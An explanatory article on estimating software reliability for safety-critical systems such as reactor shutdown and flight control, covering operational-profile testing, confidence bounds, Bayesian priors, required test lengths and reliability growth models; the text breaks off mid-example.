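# Estimating Software Reliability With and Without a Failure History: Growth Models and Operational-Profile Testing

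## What a software reliability figure means and what evidence can support it

Software reliability is the probability that a program runs without failure for a stated period in a stated environment, a definition that *Software Reliability Theory* takes from a 1991 American national standard. Engineers need such a figure when software goes into a system whose failure could kill people, because the safety analysis of the whole system must include an estimate of the software's share of the risk. They can get the figure in two main ways. A reliability growth model extrapolates from the failures that testers have seen and fixed. Operational-profile testing runs one unchanged version on inputs that resemble real use and counts any failures.

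Neither growth models nor operational-profile testing can measure software reliability the way a scale measures weight. In the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), eleven regulators and technical bodies from nine countries state that there is no way to precisely measure the actual reliability of a computer-based system. An assessor can defend only an estimate with a stated uncertainty, for one program in one kind of use.

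### The vocabulary, for a reactor shutdown system

A nuclear reactor has a shutdown system separate from the equipment that controls its power during normal operation. Suppose its software reads temperatures, pressures and coolant flow many times a second. For most of the year it only monitors these readings, but when they leave their safe range, it must release the control rods and stop the chain reaction.

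A *demand* is one complete occasion on which the plant needs the shutdown. If a coolant pump stops, for example, the demand lasts from the first abnormal reading until the rods are in. The program's input during a demand is a sequence of readings, so the number of possible demands is enormous. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997) gives the example of software that reads two variables in each of 100 successive cycles, where one input consists of 200 numbers.

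A *failure* occurs when the running program does not do what is required, for example when the reactor has to stop and the software does not stop it. A *fault* is the defect in the program that makes it fail on some inputs, such as a wrong threshold or a case the designers forgot. A fault can stay in the code for decades without causing a failure if the inputs that trigger it never arrive. Shutting down a healthy reactor is also a failure, though much less dangerous, and an assessor would normally want a separate figure for it.

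The *probability of failure on demand*, or pfd, is the chance that the software fails on a demand picked at random from its real use. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reports that the software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was required to have a pfd of 0.001, or one failure in a thousand demands on average. Software that runs continuously has no separate demands to count, so engineers use a *failure rate* instead, the expected number of failures per hour (or mile) of operation. The usual target for airliner flight control is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Some reactor control systems also have a protective function and need both kinds of target.

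A test needs an *oracle*, which decides whether each output was correct. For the shutdown system, it might be a second program that works out from the simulated accident whether and when the rods should have dropped. Real oracles sometimes reject correct runs and sometimes pass runs in which the software failed, and the second mistake is the dangerous one.

The *operational profile* is the probability distribution of the inputs and conditions that the software meets in use. Here it describes how often demands come from a stopped pump, a leak or a loss of power, and how the readings develop in each case. A document from an advisory committee of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes a real example in which researchers set out to show how to estimate the pfd of a control system at the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho. They took their demands from accident scenarios in a probabilistic risk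 assessment, which lists accident sequences with a probability for each, and their set-up included a thermal-hydraulic model of the plant.

With these terms the pfd has a short formula:

pfd = Σ p(x) · f(x)

The sum runs over all possible demands x. The profile gives p(x), the probability that a demand is x, and f(x) is 1 if the program fails on x and 0 otherwise.

### Why a fixed program has a probability of failure

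Software does not wear out. If the shutdown program fails on one exact sequence of readings, it will fail on that sequence every time until somebody corrects the fault. Reliability engineers call such failures "systematic", as opposed to the "random" failures of hardware components. Probability still applies to systematic failures, though newcomers often conclude that it does not. Littlewood and Strigini (2000) explain in *Software Reliability and Dependability* that the word "systematic" describes only the mechanism by which a fault produces a failure. When failures will occur in service is still uncertain, because nobody knows exactly which demands the plant will make or which untried demands would make the program fail. If developers knew which demands would make it fail, they would fix the fault.

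In the formula, p(x) describes real uncertainty about the future, while f(x) is fixed but unknown. Testing can reduce the assessor's ignorance of f(x), but it cannot predict which accident will come next. In practice, some failures also depend on conditions that are hard to observe, such as what other programs on the same computer are doing, so they look erratic even to the people who wrote the code. A National Academies committee noted a controversy over whether software fails randomly at all, but agreed that risk assessments of nuclear plants can use a software failure probability.

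Because the profile is part of the formula, the same program can have two different reliabilities. Suppose the shutdown software's only fault is that it misses a slow fall in pressure when one of the sensors is out of service. At plant A, one demand in 10,000 meets these conditions, so the pfd is 0.0001. Plant B has older pipework and takes its sensors out for maintenance more often, so the share is one in 500 and the pfd is 0.002. If the target is 0.001, plant A's pfd is ten times lower than the target and plant B's is twice as high. In practice, the reliability of an operating system can differ greatly from one site to another. Zhao (2026) builds on this point in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, arguing that an assessor has to specify both the intended use and what counts as a failure, because users may differ in their requirements as well as their inputs.

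### Why a count of faults is not a reliability

Fault counts are easy to obtain because every correction leaves a record. They are a poor guide to reliability because faults differ so much in *size*, the probability that a fault causes a failure on a random demand. The single fault in the example above has a size of 0.0001 at plant A and 0.002 at plant B.

The classic evidence comes from E. N. Adams of IBM, who in 1984 published an analysis of a large database of problem reports for nine software products. He sorted the faults into eight classes by the average time one fault would take to cause a failure. In every product, between 31.2% and 34.3% of the faults fell into the slowest class, which had a mean of 60,000 months, or 5,000 years. The fastest class had a mean of 19 months and held at most 1.1% of the faults in any product. The table below gives Littlewood's reproduction of the figures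 for one product. The last column is calculated from the other two by multiplying each class's share of faults by its failure rate and expressing the result as a percentage of the total.

| Mean time for one such fault to cause a failure | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% |
| 1,580 years | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| 158 years | 10.3% | 6.3% |
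| 50 years | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 16 years | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| 1.6 years | 0.7% | 42.5% |

Fewer than 2% of the faults account for about two thirds of the failures, and the most numerous class contributes very little. In Zhao's comparison, removing 100 faults that each cause a failure once every 5,000 years lowers the failure rate by 100 × 1/5,000 = 0.02 failures a year. Removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much. Counting corrections would therefore rank the first repair effort above the second, even though it improves reliability less.

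Faults are also not clearly countable. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, observe that in practice people identify a fault by the change that made the failure go away, and that many different changes would have done so. Another team debugging the same program may well end up with a different list of faults. If one programmer needs four successive corrections to fix a set of failing inputs that a more perceptive colleague would fix with one, the less able programmer has the higher count of faults found. Frankl and colleagues therefore reason about the set of inputs on which a program fails, and about how much of that set a correction removes.

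### Debug testing and operational testing

Testers run a program either to find faults or to estimate its reliability, and the results mean different things. In *debug testing*, they choose inputs to expose faults, regardless of how often those inputs occur in use. For the shutdown system, they would try extreme readings, simultaneous failures of several sensors, and values exactly on a threshold. In *operational testing*, they sample inputs from the operational profile and observe any failures that occur. Zhao compares debug testing to driving practice, where the instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres the learner finds hard, and operational testing to the driving examination.

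Suppose debug testers run 200 hard cases on the shutdown software and see three failures. The observed proportion, 1.5%, could be far above the pfd because the cases were unusually hard, or below it if the testers were wrong about where the faults are. Debug results can support an estimate of the pfd only if the testers know how much more often they ran each kind of case than it occurs in use, and reweight the outcomes accordingly.

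Whether debug testing or operational testing improves a program more is a separate and unsettled question. Debug testing may find more faults per day if testers guess well where the faults are. But operational testing tends to find large faults first, because a fault's size is defined as the chance of hitting it on any demand. Frankl and colleagues compared the two mathematically by the program's reliability after correction, and found cases in which each did better. Practitioners held stronger opinions. Followers of the Cleanroom development method generally dropped debug testing altogether, and the testing author Boris Beizer attacked the method for creating false confidence.

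### What each method needs

A *growth model* uses the failure history of a program that changes during testing. Testers run the software until it fails, developers correct the fault they think caused the failure, and testing resumes on the new version. The data are the lengths of the successive failure-free runs, measured in hours of execution or number of demands. Fitting a statistical model to these data gives an estimate of the software's current reliability and how it will change. The software has to change during testing because the corrections produce the trend that the model extrapolates. Relying on the estimate means trusting that this trend will continue and that the last correction did no harm. A new debugging team or a batch of new functions could disrupt the trend. Growth models are attractive because they use the debugging record, and many projects budget little or no testing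 of the finished version.

*Operational-profile testing* requires a fixed version of the software. Testers draw demands from the profile, run them and use the oracle to judge each result, then record the number of demands run and the number of failures seen. Zero failures is a usable result. If a failure occurs and developers correct the fault, Littlewood conservatively advises treating the corrected program as new and counting only the demands run since the correction. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software lists the assumptions that must hold: the tests reflect actual operating conditions, they are independent of one another, and the oracle would detect any failure. Independence is plausible for a shutdown system, whose demands come a long time apart. It is much less plausible for flight control, where each set of sensor readings closely resembles the one before, so testers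 may have to treat a long stretch of flight as a single test.

Growth models also need realistic inputs. If the failure record comes from debug testing, the intervals between failures depend on which cases the testers chose, and the trend may not resemble what users would see.

### Confidence bounds, priors and posteriors

Either way, the assessor has to estimate an unknown probability from a limited sample. Suppose someone tosses a bent coin five times, with heads standing for failure, and it lands tails every time. Dividing heads by tosses gives an estimated chance of heads of zero. That estimate is unsafe, because a coin that lands heads one time in ten would also give five tails in a row 59% of the time.

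A *confidence bound* is a value that the true chance is claimed not to exceed, with a stated confidence. A coin with a 0.45 chance of heads gives five tails in a row about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), and a coin with a higher chance of heads does so less often. Someone who gets five tails in a row can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the coin's chance of heads is at most 0.45. The 95% reflects how rarely a coin above that bound would give this result, not the probability that this coin is below it. The same tosses support a bound of 0.37 with 90% confidence, so a bound is meaningless without its confidence level.

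To get a probability for this particular coin, the assessor has to assume something about the mix of coins in the drawer. Suppose it held 90 good coins, with a 0.1 chance of heads, and 10 bad ones, with a 0.5 chance. Before the first toss, the coin has a 90% probability of being good and a 10% probability of being bad. This distribution is the assessor's *prior*. Five tails in a row have a probability of 0.59 with a good coin and 0.031 with a bad one. Multiplying each by the prior probability of that type of coin gives 0.9 × 0.59 = 0.531 for good and 0.1 × 0.031 = 0.003 for bad. After five tails, the probability that the coin is bad is therefore 0.003/(0.531 + 0.003), or about 0.6%. The updated distribution is the *posterior*.

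If the drawer instead holds 10 good coins and 90 bad ones, the same five tails leave a 32% probability that the coin is bad, and so worse than the 95% confidence bound. That bound is still 0.45, because its calculation does not use the mix of coins in the drawer. The posterior also gives what a user most wants to know, the chance of failure next time, which is 10% with the mostly good drawer and 23% with the mostly bad one.

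Strigini and Littlewood treat a delivered program as one drawn at random from all the programs that the same development process might have produced. They imagine two components with the same reliability target. One is small and simple, the work of a competent team that has inspected it thoroughly, and the other is large and comes from a company notorious for poor quality. At a fixed confidence level, both must pass the same number of tests, whereas a prior lets the assessor require more from the component that deserves more suspicion. Nobody can examine all the programs that the process might have produced, so somebody has to state a prior and defend it. If customer and supplier disagree widely, Strigini and Littlewood think that adopting the more pessimistic prior may be the only practical solution. They prefer the Bayesian approach, in which the assessor reasons from prior to posterior,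 but accept confidence bounds as a legitimate basis for agreeing on acceptance, provided that nobody misreads them. With a large amount of test data, the two approaches often give similar figures.

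## Setting the target and working out how much testing it needs

### From the system's target to the software's

The reliability target for a program comes from a safety analysis of the larger system. Suppose a reactor needs its shutdown system about once a year, and the safety analysis allows at most one failed shutdown in a million years. The protection as a whole must then have a pfd of 10⁻⁶. If a simple hard-wired system backs up the software, and would fail on one in a thousand of the demands that the software misses, the software itself needs a pfd of 10⁻³. If the two systems share sensors, the back-up might instead fail on one in a hundred of those demands, and the software would then need a pfd of 10⁻⁴.

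Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a reactor protection system whose target could be as modest as 10⁻³ because the plant had other lines of defence, notably a secondary system without software. Targets can change when the evidence falls short. The original target for the Sizewell B software was 10⁻⁴, but Littlewood reports a consensus that the evidence supported only 10⁻³. A re-examination of the plant's safety case then showed that 10⁻³ was enough.

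Regulators may limit what an operator can claim for software, whatever the analysis requires. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at the British nuclear regulator, gives 10⁻⁴ as the best pfd that anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system. According to the Finnish regulator STUK, Finnish rules in the 1990s required a reactor's emergency shutdown to have a failure probability below 10⁻⁵ per demand. Under ONR's limit, a single computer-based system could not meet that requirement alone.

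Aviation engineers derived their figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour by dividing an overall accident rate among possible failures. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from an objective of less than one accident in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, for all of an aircraft's systems. It assumes that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, which leaves 10⁻⁹ for each. The training company Sassofia (2024) describes the figure of 100 as arbitrary. The resulting rate is still not extravagant, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have a probability of about 0.1 of suffering at least one such failure in 30 years, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

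It is less clear whether the aviation figure applies to software. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, writes in *System Design and Analysis* (2024) that its probability values are not accident-rate goals and are only for evaluating "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard. Littlewood and Strigini quote the requirement as excluding software faults. But they argue that if the figure came from a risk analysis of the aircraft, it would have to cover all failures, including those due to design.

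### Choosing between a pfd, a failure rate and a mission

The reliability target for a shutdown system is a probability of failure on demand (pfd), and the target for a continuous control system is a failure rate. If the system's work has a natural length, the assessor can instead state the probability of completing one mission without failure. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this for flight control because safety-related failures are most likely at take-off and landing. A rate per flight may therefore make more sense than a rate per hour.

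Some systems also need an availability target, which limits the total time out of service. One key computer system in a US air traffic control project was allowed no more than three seconds of downtime a year. Total downtime can be a misleading measure, though, because frequent short outages are probably more dangerous to air traffic than rare long ones.

The measures convert into one another under simple assumptions. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of surviving T hours is e^(−λT), so a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives a probability of failure of about 10⁻⁸ on a ten-hour flight. For a system that acts on demand, the failure rate is the probability of failure on demand (pfd) multiplied by the demand rate. With a pfd of 10⁻³ and one demand a year, the expected rate is one failure in a thousand years.

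This conversion greatly affects how long testing takes. A simulator can present a shutdown system with a thousand years' worth of demands in about a week, if each demand takes ten minutes. Flight-control software instead has to build up hours of operation, and running it faster than real time is often difficult.

### How long a failure-free test must be

The calculation is the bent-coin calculation in reverse: the assessor fixes the bound and asks how many successes would support it. If the pfd is p and the demands are independent, the probability of n demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A program whose pfd is exactly the target, p₀, passes with probability (1 − p₀)ⁿ, and any worse program passes less often. To claim the target with confidence 1 − α, the assessor makes n large enough that this probability is at most α:

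(1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ α, and therefore n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p₀)

For a pfd of 0.001 at 99% confidence, p₀ is 0.001 and α is 0.01. The formula gives 4.60517/0.0010005 = 4,602.9, so the software must handle 4,603 demands without a failure. The agreed test in the reactor case that Littlewood and Wright describe had 5,000 demands.

For software that runs continuously with failure rate λ, the probability of t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). The required failure-free test time is t = −ln α / λ₀, where λ₀ is the target rate. The table applies both formulas. Its last column assumes that one copy runs day and night, each simulated demand takes ten minutes, and continuous systems run in real time.

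| Target | Failure-free test for 95% confidence | Failure-free test for 99% confidence | Duration of the 99% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| pfd of 0.001 | 2,995 demands | 4,603 demands | 32 days |
| pfd of 0.0001 | 29,956 demands | 46,050 demands | 320 days |
| pfd of 0.00001 | 299,572 demands | 460,515 demands | 8.8 years |
| 10⁻⁴ failures per hour | 29,957 hours | 46,052 hours | 5.3 years |
| 10⁻⁹ failures per hour | 3.0 billion hours | 4.6 billion hours | 525,000 years |

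When the target is small, the amount of testing needed can be approximated without logarithms as 3 divided by the target for 95% confidence, or 4.6 divided by the target for 99%. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, uses these multipliers to work out test lengths for the safety levels in the international standard IEC 61508. A target ten times stricter needs ten times as much testing, while going from 95% to 99% confidence adds only about 50%. ONR expects conservative estimates to have 95% to 99% confidence, so the choice of confidence level affects the amount of testing far less than the choice of target.

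Tests of tens of thousands of demands are feasible. Littlewood reports that the Sizewell B software underwent a test of 46,000.

Testing with the number of demands the formula gives makes bad software unlikely to pass, but good software can easily fail too. Suppose the true pfd is 0.0001, ten times better than a target of 0.001. The probability of at least one failure in 4,603 demands is still 1 − 0.9999⁴⁶⁰³, or 37%. A project that wants a 95% chance of passing at the first attempt has to build software with a pfd of about 0.000011, which is 90 times better than the target.

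### Life testing at aviation levels

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA calculated how much life testing it would take to verify aviation-level reliability. In life testing, the traditional way to measure hardware reliability, engineers run several copies of a product under realistic conditions until a chosen number have failed. If they replace each copy that fails, a test with n copies and r failures has an expected length of μ · r/n, where μ is the mean time to failure.

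Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. This is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour and corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. With one copy on test, the expected time to the first failure is 1.14 million years. With ten copies it is 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it is 114 years. They add that the cost of fault-tolerant systems rarely allows more than ten copies on test.

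Even the figure of 114 years is optimistic, because it is the average wait for one failure, and one failure is weak evidence. If the test stops at the first failure and rejects a good system only 5% of the time, it will accept a system ten times worse more than half the time. Butler and Finelli need three failures to reduce the chance of accepting the worse system to about 1%, which raises the expected duration with 10,000 copies to 342 years. A failure-free test at 99% confidence would take about 525 years. Butler and Finelli also conclude that growth models do not reduce the amount of testing enough to reach such targets.

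Software that rarely receives an input is an exception. A program that receives ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in a ten-hour mission, and a failure on any one could ruin the mission. A program that receives one input an hour handles only ten in the same mission, so its probability of failure per input can be much higher for the same mission target. Butler and Finelli calculated the expected time to see one failure if each test takes a tenth of a second. The middle column of the table below is calculated from the mission target and the input rate.

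| Inputs in operation | Allowed probability of failure per input | Expected test time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per second | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per second | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 114,000 years |
| 1 per minute | 1.7 × 10⁻¹² | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 10⁻¹⁰ | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 16 days |

The short test times in the last rows assume that each input takes only a tenth of a second to test. Butler and Finelli expect slower systems to take longer over each input, and checking the answer may take longer than producing it. For a shutdown system with one demand a month and ten minutes of simulation per demand, testing would take about 260 years instead of 16 days. Testing a shutdown system is practical because its demands are rare and other protection keeps its target modest. Testers also cannot change how often the software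 receives an input, and flight control needs at least about ten inputs a second.

### What a failure-free run predicts

Littlewood and Wright warn that a test supporting a pfd bound of 0.001 with 99% confidence does not justify treating the program's pfd as 0.001. The remaining 1% covers every pfd from 0.001 to 1. The bound doesn't show how much that range adds to the risk, so a prediction needs a prior, as it did for the bent coin.

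Littlewood and Strigini work out the prediction for an assessor who starts from ignorance. They assume a constant but unknown failure rate λ, and a prior that treats all values of λ as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, the posterior density of λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). For any given λ, the probability of surviving a further t hours is e^(−λt). Averaging that over the posterior gives:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t)

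The integral runs over all rates from zero upwards. If t equals t₀, the answer is one half, so software that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. The chance of running without a failure is 9% for another 10,000 hours and 0.1% for another million.

The same result holds for demands, with a small correction. Starting from a uniform prior for the pfd, Littlewood and Wright calculate that 4,602 failure-free demands are needed to be 99% sure that it is below 0.001, one fewer than the classical formula requires. After that test, the probability that the next 1,000 demands produce no failures is 82%. That may be high enough for an operator who expects one demand a year, but perhaps not for one who expects hundreds.

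The formula also shows why an assessor who starts from ignorance cannot practically support claims of extreme reliability. The median time to failure (the time that the software has an even chance of surviving) is t₀, so claiming a median of a billion hours requires a billion hours of failure-free operation.

An obvious objection is that nobody is that ignorant. A prior that treats a rate of 1,000 failures an hour as no less plausible than one failure a year does not describe what an engineer believes about tested software. Littlewood and Strigini accept that this prior is unrealistic, and ask what a more informed assessor would have to believe. Their example has a required median of one million hours and a failure-free test of 1,000 hours. They describe the assessor's beliefs with a gamma distribution, a family of curves whose shape and scale depend on two numbers, a and b. The probability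 of surviving t more hours is then:

((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

One prior that meets the requirement has a = 0.11 and b = 837.2. Before any testing, an assessor with this prior gives the software a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours, and the 1,000-hour test raises that to 50%. With a = 0.5 and b = 332,333, the chance before testing is 49.9%, so the test changes almost nothing. In both cases, nearly all the confidence comes from the prior, and the assessor would need other evidence to justify it, such as the record of similar products or a mathematical proof.

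Using confidence bounds instead of Bayesian estimates does not close a gap of several orders of magnitude either. Littlewood and Strigini find that the two approaches usually agree to within a factor of ten unless the prior is extremely strong.

### Deciding whether the target is within reach

Before testing starts, an assessor can check whether a target is testable by multiplying the target failure probability per demand, or failure rate per hour, by the number of demands or hours the project can run. A failure-free test of that length can support the target with 99% confidence if the product is at least 4.6, and with 95% confidence if it is at least 3. If the product is below 3, even a failure-free test can't support the target at either level.

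Suppose a project can run ten simulators day and night for a year. At ten minutes per demand, they complete about 526,000 demands. Multiplying that by a pfd target of 10⁻⁵ gives 5.3, which is enough testing, but a target of 10⁻⁶ gives only 0.53, which is not. For software that controls a process continuously in real time, the same ten machines provide about 88,000 hours, enough for a target of 10⁻⁴ failures per hour but not for 10⁻⁵. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, reports a similar practical limit, finding that realistic testing is unlikely to show a rate better than 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ failures per hour.

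If the target is out of reach, the designers may be able to relax it by adding protection outside the software. Bishop writes the accident rate as the software's dangerous failure rate multiplied by the probability that such a failure leads to an accident. He estimates that using several different versions of the software might reduce accidents by a factor of 100 at most, and human intervention by another factor of ten. With both reductions, a demonstrated failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour would give an accident rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 100 times a target of 10⁻⁹.

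Software may be safe even when testing can't show that it meets its target. Bishop calculates that if each of 100 critical systems on every airliner failed catastrophically at 10⁻⁴ per hour, the world's airlines would have about 500,000 fatal accidents a year. The actual number was about 40, from all causes. Avionics software clearly performs much better than tests can show, but nobody can use its later record to justify the decision to put it into service.

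In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found that their basic message still held after about 20 years. Faster and cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible, so it mattered more whether the test equipment and the oracle were trustworthy. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor needed a pfd of 10⁻⁹, compared with 10⁻⁷ for the one at Sizewell B. They rejected the fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ that other writers had attributed to them. They wrote that the limit always applies to a claim made with a level of confidence, and that it depends on the system and the evidence assessors can collect about it. A nuclear protection system may have only a few lines of code and no operating system, whereas air traffic control relies on huge networks of interacting programs.

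## Estimating reliability from a record of failures: growth models

### From a failure log to a prediction

A short sample failure log in *Software Reliability Theory* can illustrate how an assessor uses a growth model. It records 24 failures in 70.7 hours. The first three gaps between failures are 0.5, 1.2 and 2.8 hours, and the last three are 5.2, 7.2 and 10.7 hours.

Testers start by recording how long the software ran before each failure. The best measure is execution time, the time the processor spends on the program, because a program that isn't running can't fail. Until 1975 modellers used calendar time, which also reflects staffing and workload, and found the best curve changed from project to project. John Musa's switch to execution time simplified the models and improved their predictions. When testers can't measure execution time directly, Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying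 Software Validation*, suggest counting commands and multiplying by the average processor time per command. For a shutdown system, the natural measure is the number of demands.

If developers cannot correct a fault at once, Musa and Ackerman leave repeat occurrences of the same failure out of the count.

Before fitting anything, the assessor checks that the gaps really are getting longer. A common check is the Laplace test, which compares the average time of the failures, t̄, with the midpoint of the test period, T/2:

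u = (t̄ − T/2) / (T/√(12n))

If the failure rate is constant, the n failures scatter evenly over the period and u is close to zero. A clearly negative u means that they are concentrated in the first half. The sample log ends at its last failure, so T is the time of that failure and t̄ is the average time of the other 23. Here t̄ is 25.5 hours, the midpoint of the period is 35.4 hours, and u = −2.32. A constant failure rate would produce a value that low only about 1% of the time, so the log shows reliability growth, the trend that a growth model needs in order to extrapolate.

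The assessor then fits a model to the log and uses it to predict future failures. The Goel-Okumoto model, described below, estimates that the program in the log would eventually fail 31.9 times, so about eight failures are still to come. Its present failure rate is about 0.16 per hour, or one failure every 6.4 hours. Reaching a rate of 0.01 per hour would take about 210 hours of testing in total, 139 more than the testers have done.

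### Four models

The main difference between growth models is how much each correction is supposed to lower the failure rate. In the oldest of the four, which Jelinski and Moranda published in 1972, every correction lowers it by the same amount. The program starts with N faults, and each contributes φ to the failure rate. While testers wait for the i-th failure, i − 1 faults have gone, and the rate is:

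λᵢ = φ(N − i + 1)

*Function Based Nonlinear Least Squares and Application to Jelinski–Moranda Software Reliability Model* (2011) lists the model's assumptions. The faults are independent, developers remove each one immediately without adding another, and the failure rate stays constant between failures. Each fault must also be as likely to cause a failure in testing as in real use. The assumption that all faults cause failures equally often is the least believable, given Adams's finding that some IBM faults caused failures thousands of times as often as others.

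The Goel-Okumoto model uses the same idea for a smooth curve. The expected number of failures by time t, and the failure rate, are:

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)) and λ(t) = ab·e^(−bt)

Here a is the expected number of failures if testing went on forever, and b is the rate at which testing finds each remaining fault. The failure rate also equals b(a − m), so each expected failure lowers it by b. The failures form a Poisson process, so the counts in separate periods are independent. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) describes the model as mathematically equivalent to Jelinski-Moranda, except that N is a fixed number of faults and a is an average. This difference matters when the log is short. Fitted to the same 24 failures, Jelinski-Moranda gives 29 faults and a present failure rate of 0.12 per hour, a quarter lower than the Goel-Okumoto figure.

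Musa and Okumoto (1984), in *A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability Measurement*, proposed a curve for faults of unequal size. Since large faults tend to show up first, early corrections should help more than late ones. In their model, each failure and its correction lower the rate by a constant proportion instead of a constant amount, λ = λ₀e^(−θm), which leads to:

λ(t) = λ₀/(1 + λ₀θt) and m(t) = (1/θ) ln(1 + λ₀θt)

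The initial failure rate is λ₀, and θ controls how much each correction lowers the rate. With θ = 0.05, each correction removes about 5% of the current rate. Musa and Ackerman consider the model particularly suitable when users perform some operations far more often than others. The expected number of failures grows without limit, so modellers often describe the model as having infinitely many faults. In *Software Reliability Growth*, Malaiya (2020) considers that label misleading, because over any realistic test period the predicted number of failures stays below the number of faults in the program.

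All three curves fall steadily, as if no correction ever made matters worse. Littlewood and Verrall dropped that assumption. Tian (2023), in *Software Reliability and Safety*, classes theirs as a Bayesian model: the time to the i-th failure has a constant rate λᵢ, but λᵢ itself is uncertain. It has a gamma distribution with shape α and a second parameter ψ(i), which increases as corrections accumulate, for example as β₀ + β₁i. Averaging over the possible rates gives:

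P(no failure for t hours) = (ψ(i)/(ψ(i) + t))^α

Suppose α = 2 and ψ(i) = 10 + 5i hours. The mean time from the ninth failure to the tenth is then 60 hours, and from the tenth to the eleventh it is 65. The program is improving on average, but the tenth correction has a 47% probability of having made it worse under this model, compared with zero under the other models.

Tian's lectures give a simpler way to allow for failed corrections, a variant of Jelinski-Moranda with the rate φ(N − p(i − 1)). If p is 0.9, each correction removes nine tenths of a fault on average. Neither approach fully deals with the case that worries a safety assessor, a correction that makes the software worse. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the harm such a correction can do has no upper limit, and that most growth models either assume perfect corrections or average the setbacks into the long-term trend.

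### Maximum-likelihood fitting, and why it needs failures

The usual way to fit these models is maximum likelihood. The assessor writes down the probability of the observed log as a function of the model's unknown parameters, then chooses the values that make it largest. Under Jelinski-Moranda, the probability density of a gap of xᵢ hours is λᵢe^(−λᵢxᵢ), and the likelihood is the product of these terms over all the gaps. For Goel-Okumoto, with n failures in T hours, the best values satisfy two equations:

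a = n/(1 − e^(−bT)) and 1/b − T/(e^(bT) − 1) = t̄

This time t̄ includes the last failure. In the sample log, t̄ is 27.4 hours, and the second equation gives b = 0.0198 per hour. The first equation then gives a = 31.9.

The second equation has a solution only if the average failure time is less than half the test period, because its left side falls from T/2 towards zero as b rises from zero. Otherwise the method gives no finite estimate of a. The likelihood keeps rising as b shrinks and a grows, and the fitted model approaches one with a constant failure rate and infinitely many faults, each with a negligible effect. Similarly, when a log ends at a failure, the Jelinski-Moranda estimate of N is finite only if the Laplace statistic is negative.

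A log can cross that line several times during testing. The table shows the Jelinski-Moranda estimates an assessor would have calculated at different points in the sample log.

| Failures so far | Hours of testing | Estimated number of faults | Estimated present rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25.2 | 37 | 0.38 |
| 15 | 29.2 | infinite | 0.51 |
| 16 | 31.9 | 374 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 44.1 | 49 | 0.34 |
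| 24 | 70.7 | 29 | 0.12 |

Adding one more failure to the record changes the estimated number of faults from infinity to 374, and adding another eight lowers it to 29. The estimated rate changes much less. Predictions of when the software will reach its target depend on both estimates.

N and φ cannot be estimated separately from a single failure. If the program failed once, after ten hours, the likelihood depends only on the product φN. A program that had one fault and now has none fits the data exactly as well as one that had a thousand faults and will go on failing about every ten hours.

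With no failures, the likelihood under Goel-Okumoto is e^(−m(T)), which is largest when m(T) is zero. The maximum likelihood estimate of the failure rate is therefore zero, whether the test lasted an hour or ten years. So a growth model can't usefully estimate the reliability of a shutdown system that passes all its tests, although the same tests can support a confidence bound.

Musa and Ackerman recommend measuring reliability only for components large enough to produce statistically useful data, for example a component with 5,000 lines of code and five faults per thousand lines, which gives 25 faults. Estimates can have wide confidence limits even after many failures. In their example, testing had produced 98 failures in 11 hours of processor time. A version of the Goel-Okumoto model fitted to this record estimated 105 eventual failures, with a 95% upper limit of 115, and a present rate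 of 0.85 failures per hour, with an upper limit of 1.47. The most likely amount of further testing was 4.9 hours, with 95% limits of 2.0 and 10.2 hours.

### Two curves that agree at 300 hours

Those limits take the chosen model as correct. Choosing a different model can change the prediction much more. Take a Goel-Okumoto curve with a = 100 and b = 0.01 per hour. After 300 hours:

m(300) = 100(1 − e⁻³) = 95.0 failures

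λ(300) = 100 × 0.01 × e⁻³ = 0.0498 failures per hour

The rate falls to a target of 0.0001 per hour when e^(−0.01t) = 0.0001, which gives t = 100 × ln 10,000 = 921 hours. The testers have 621 hours of testing left and should expect five more failures.

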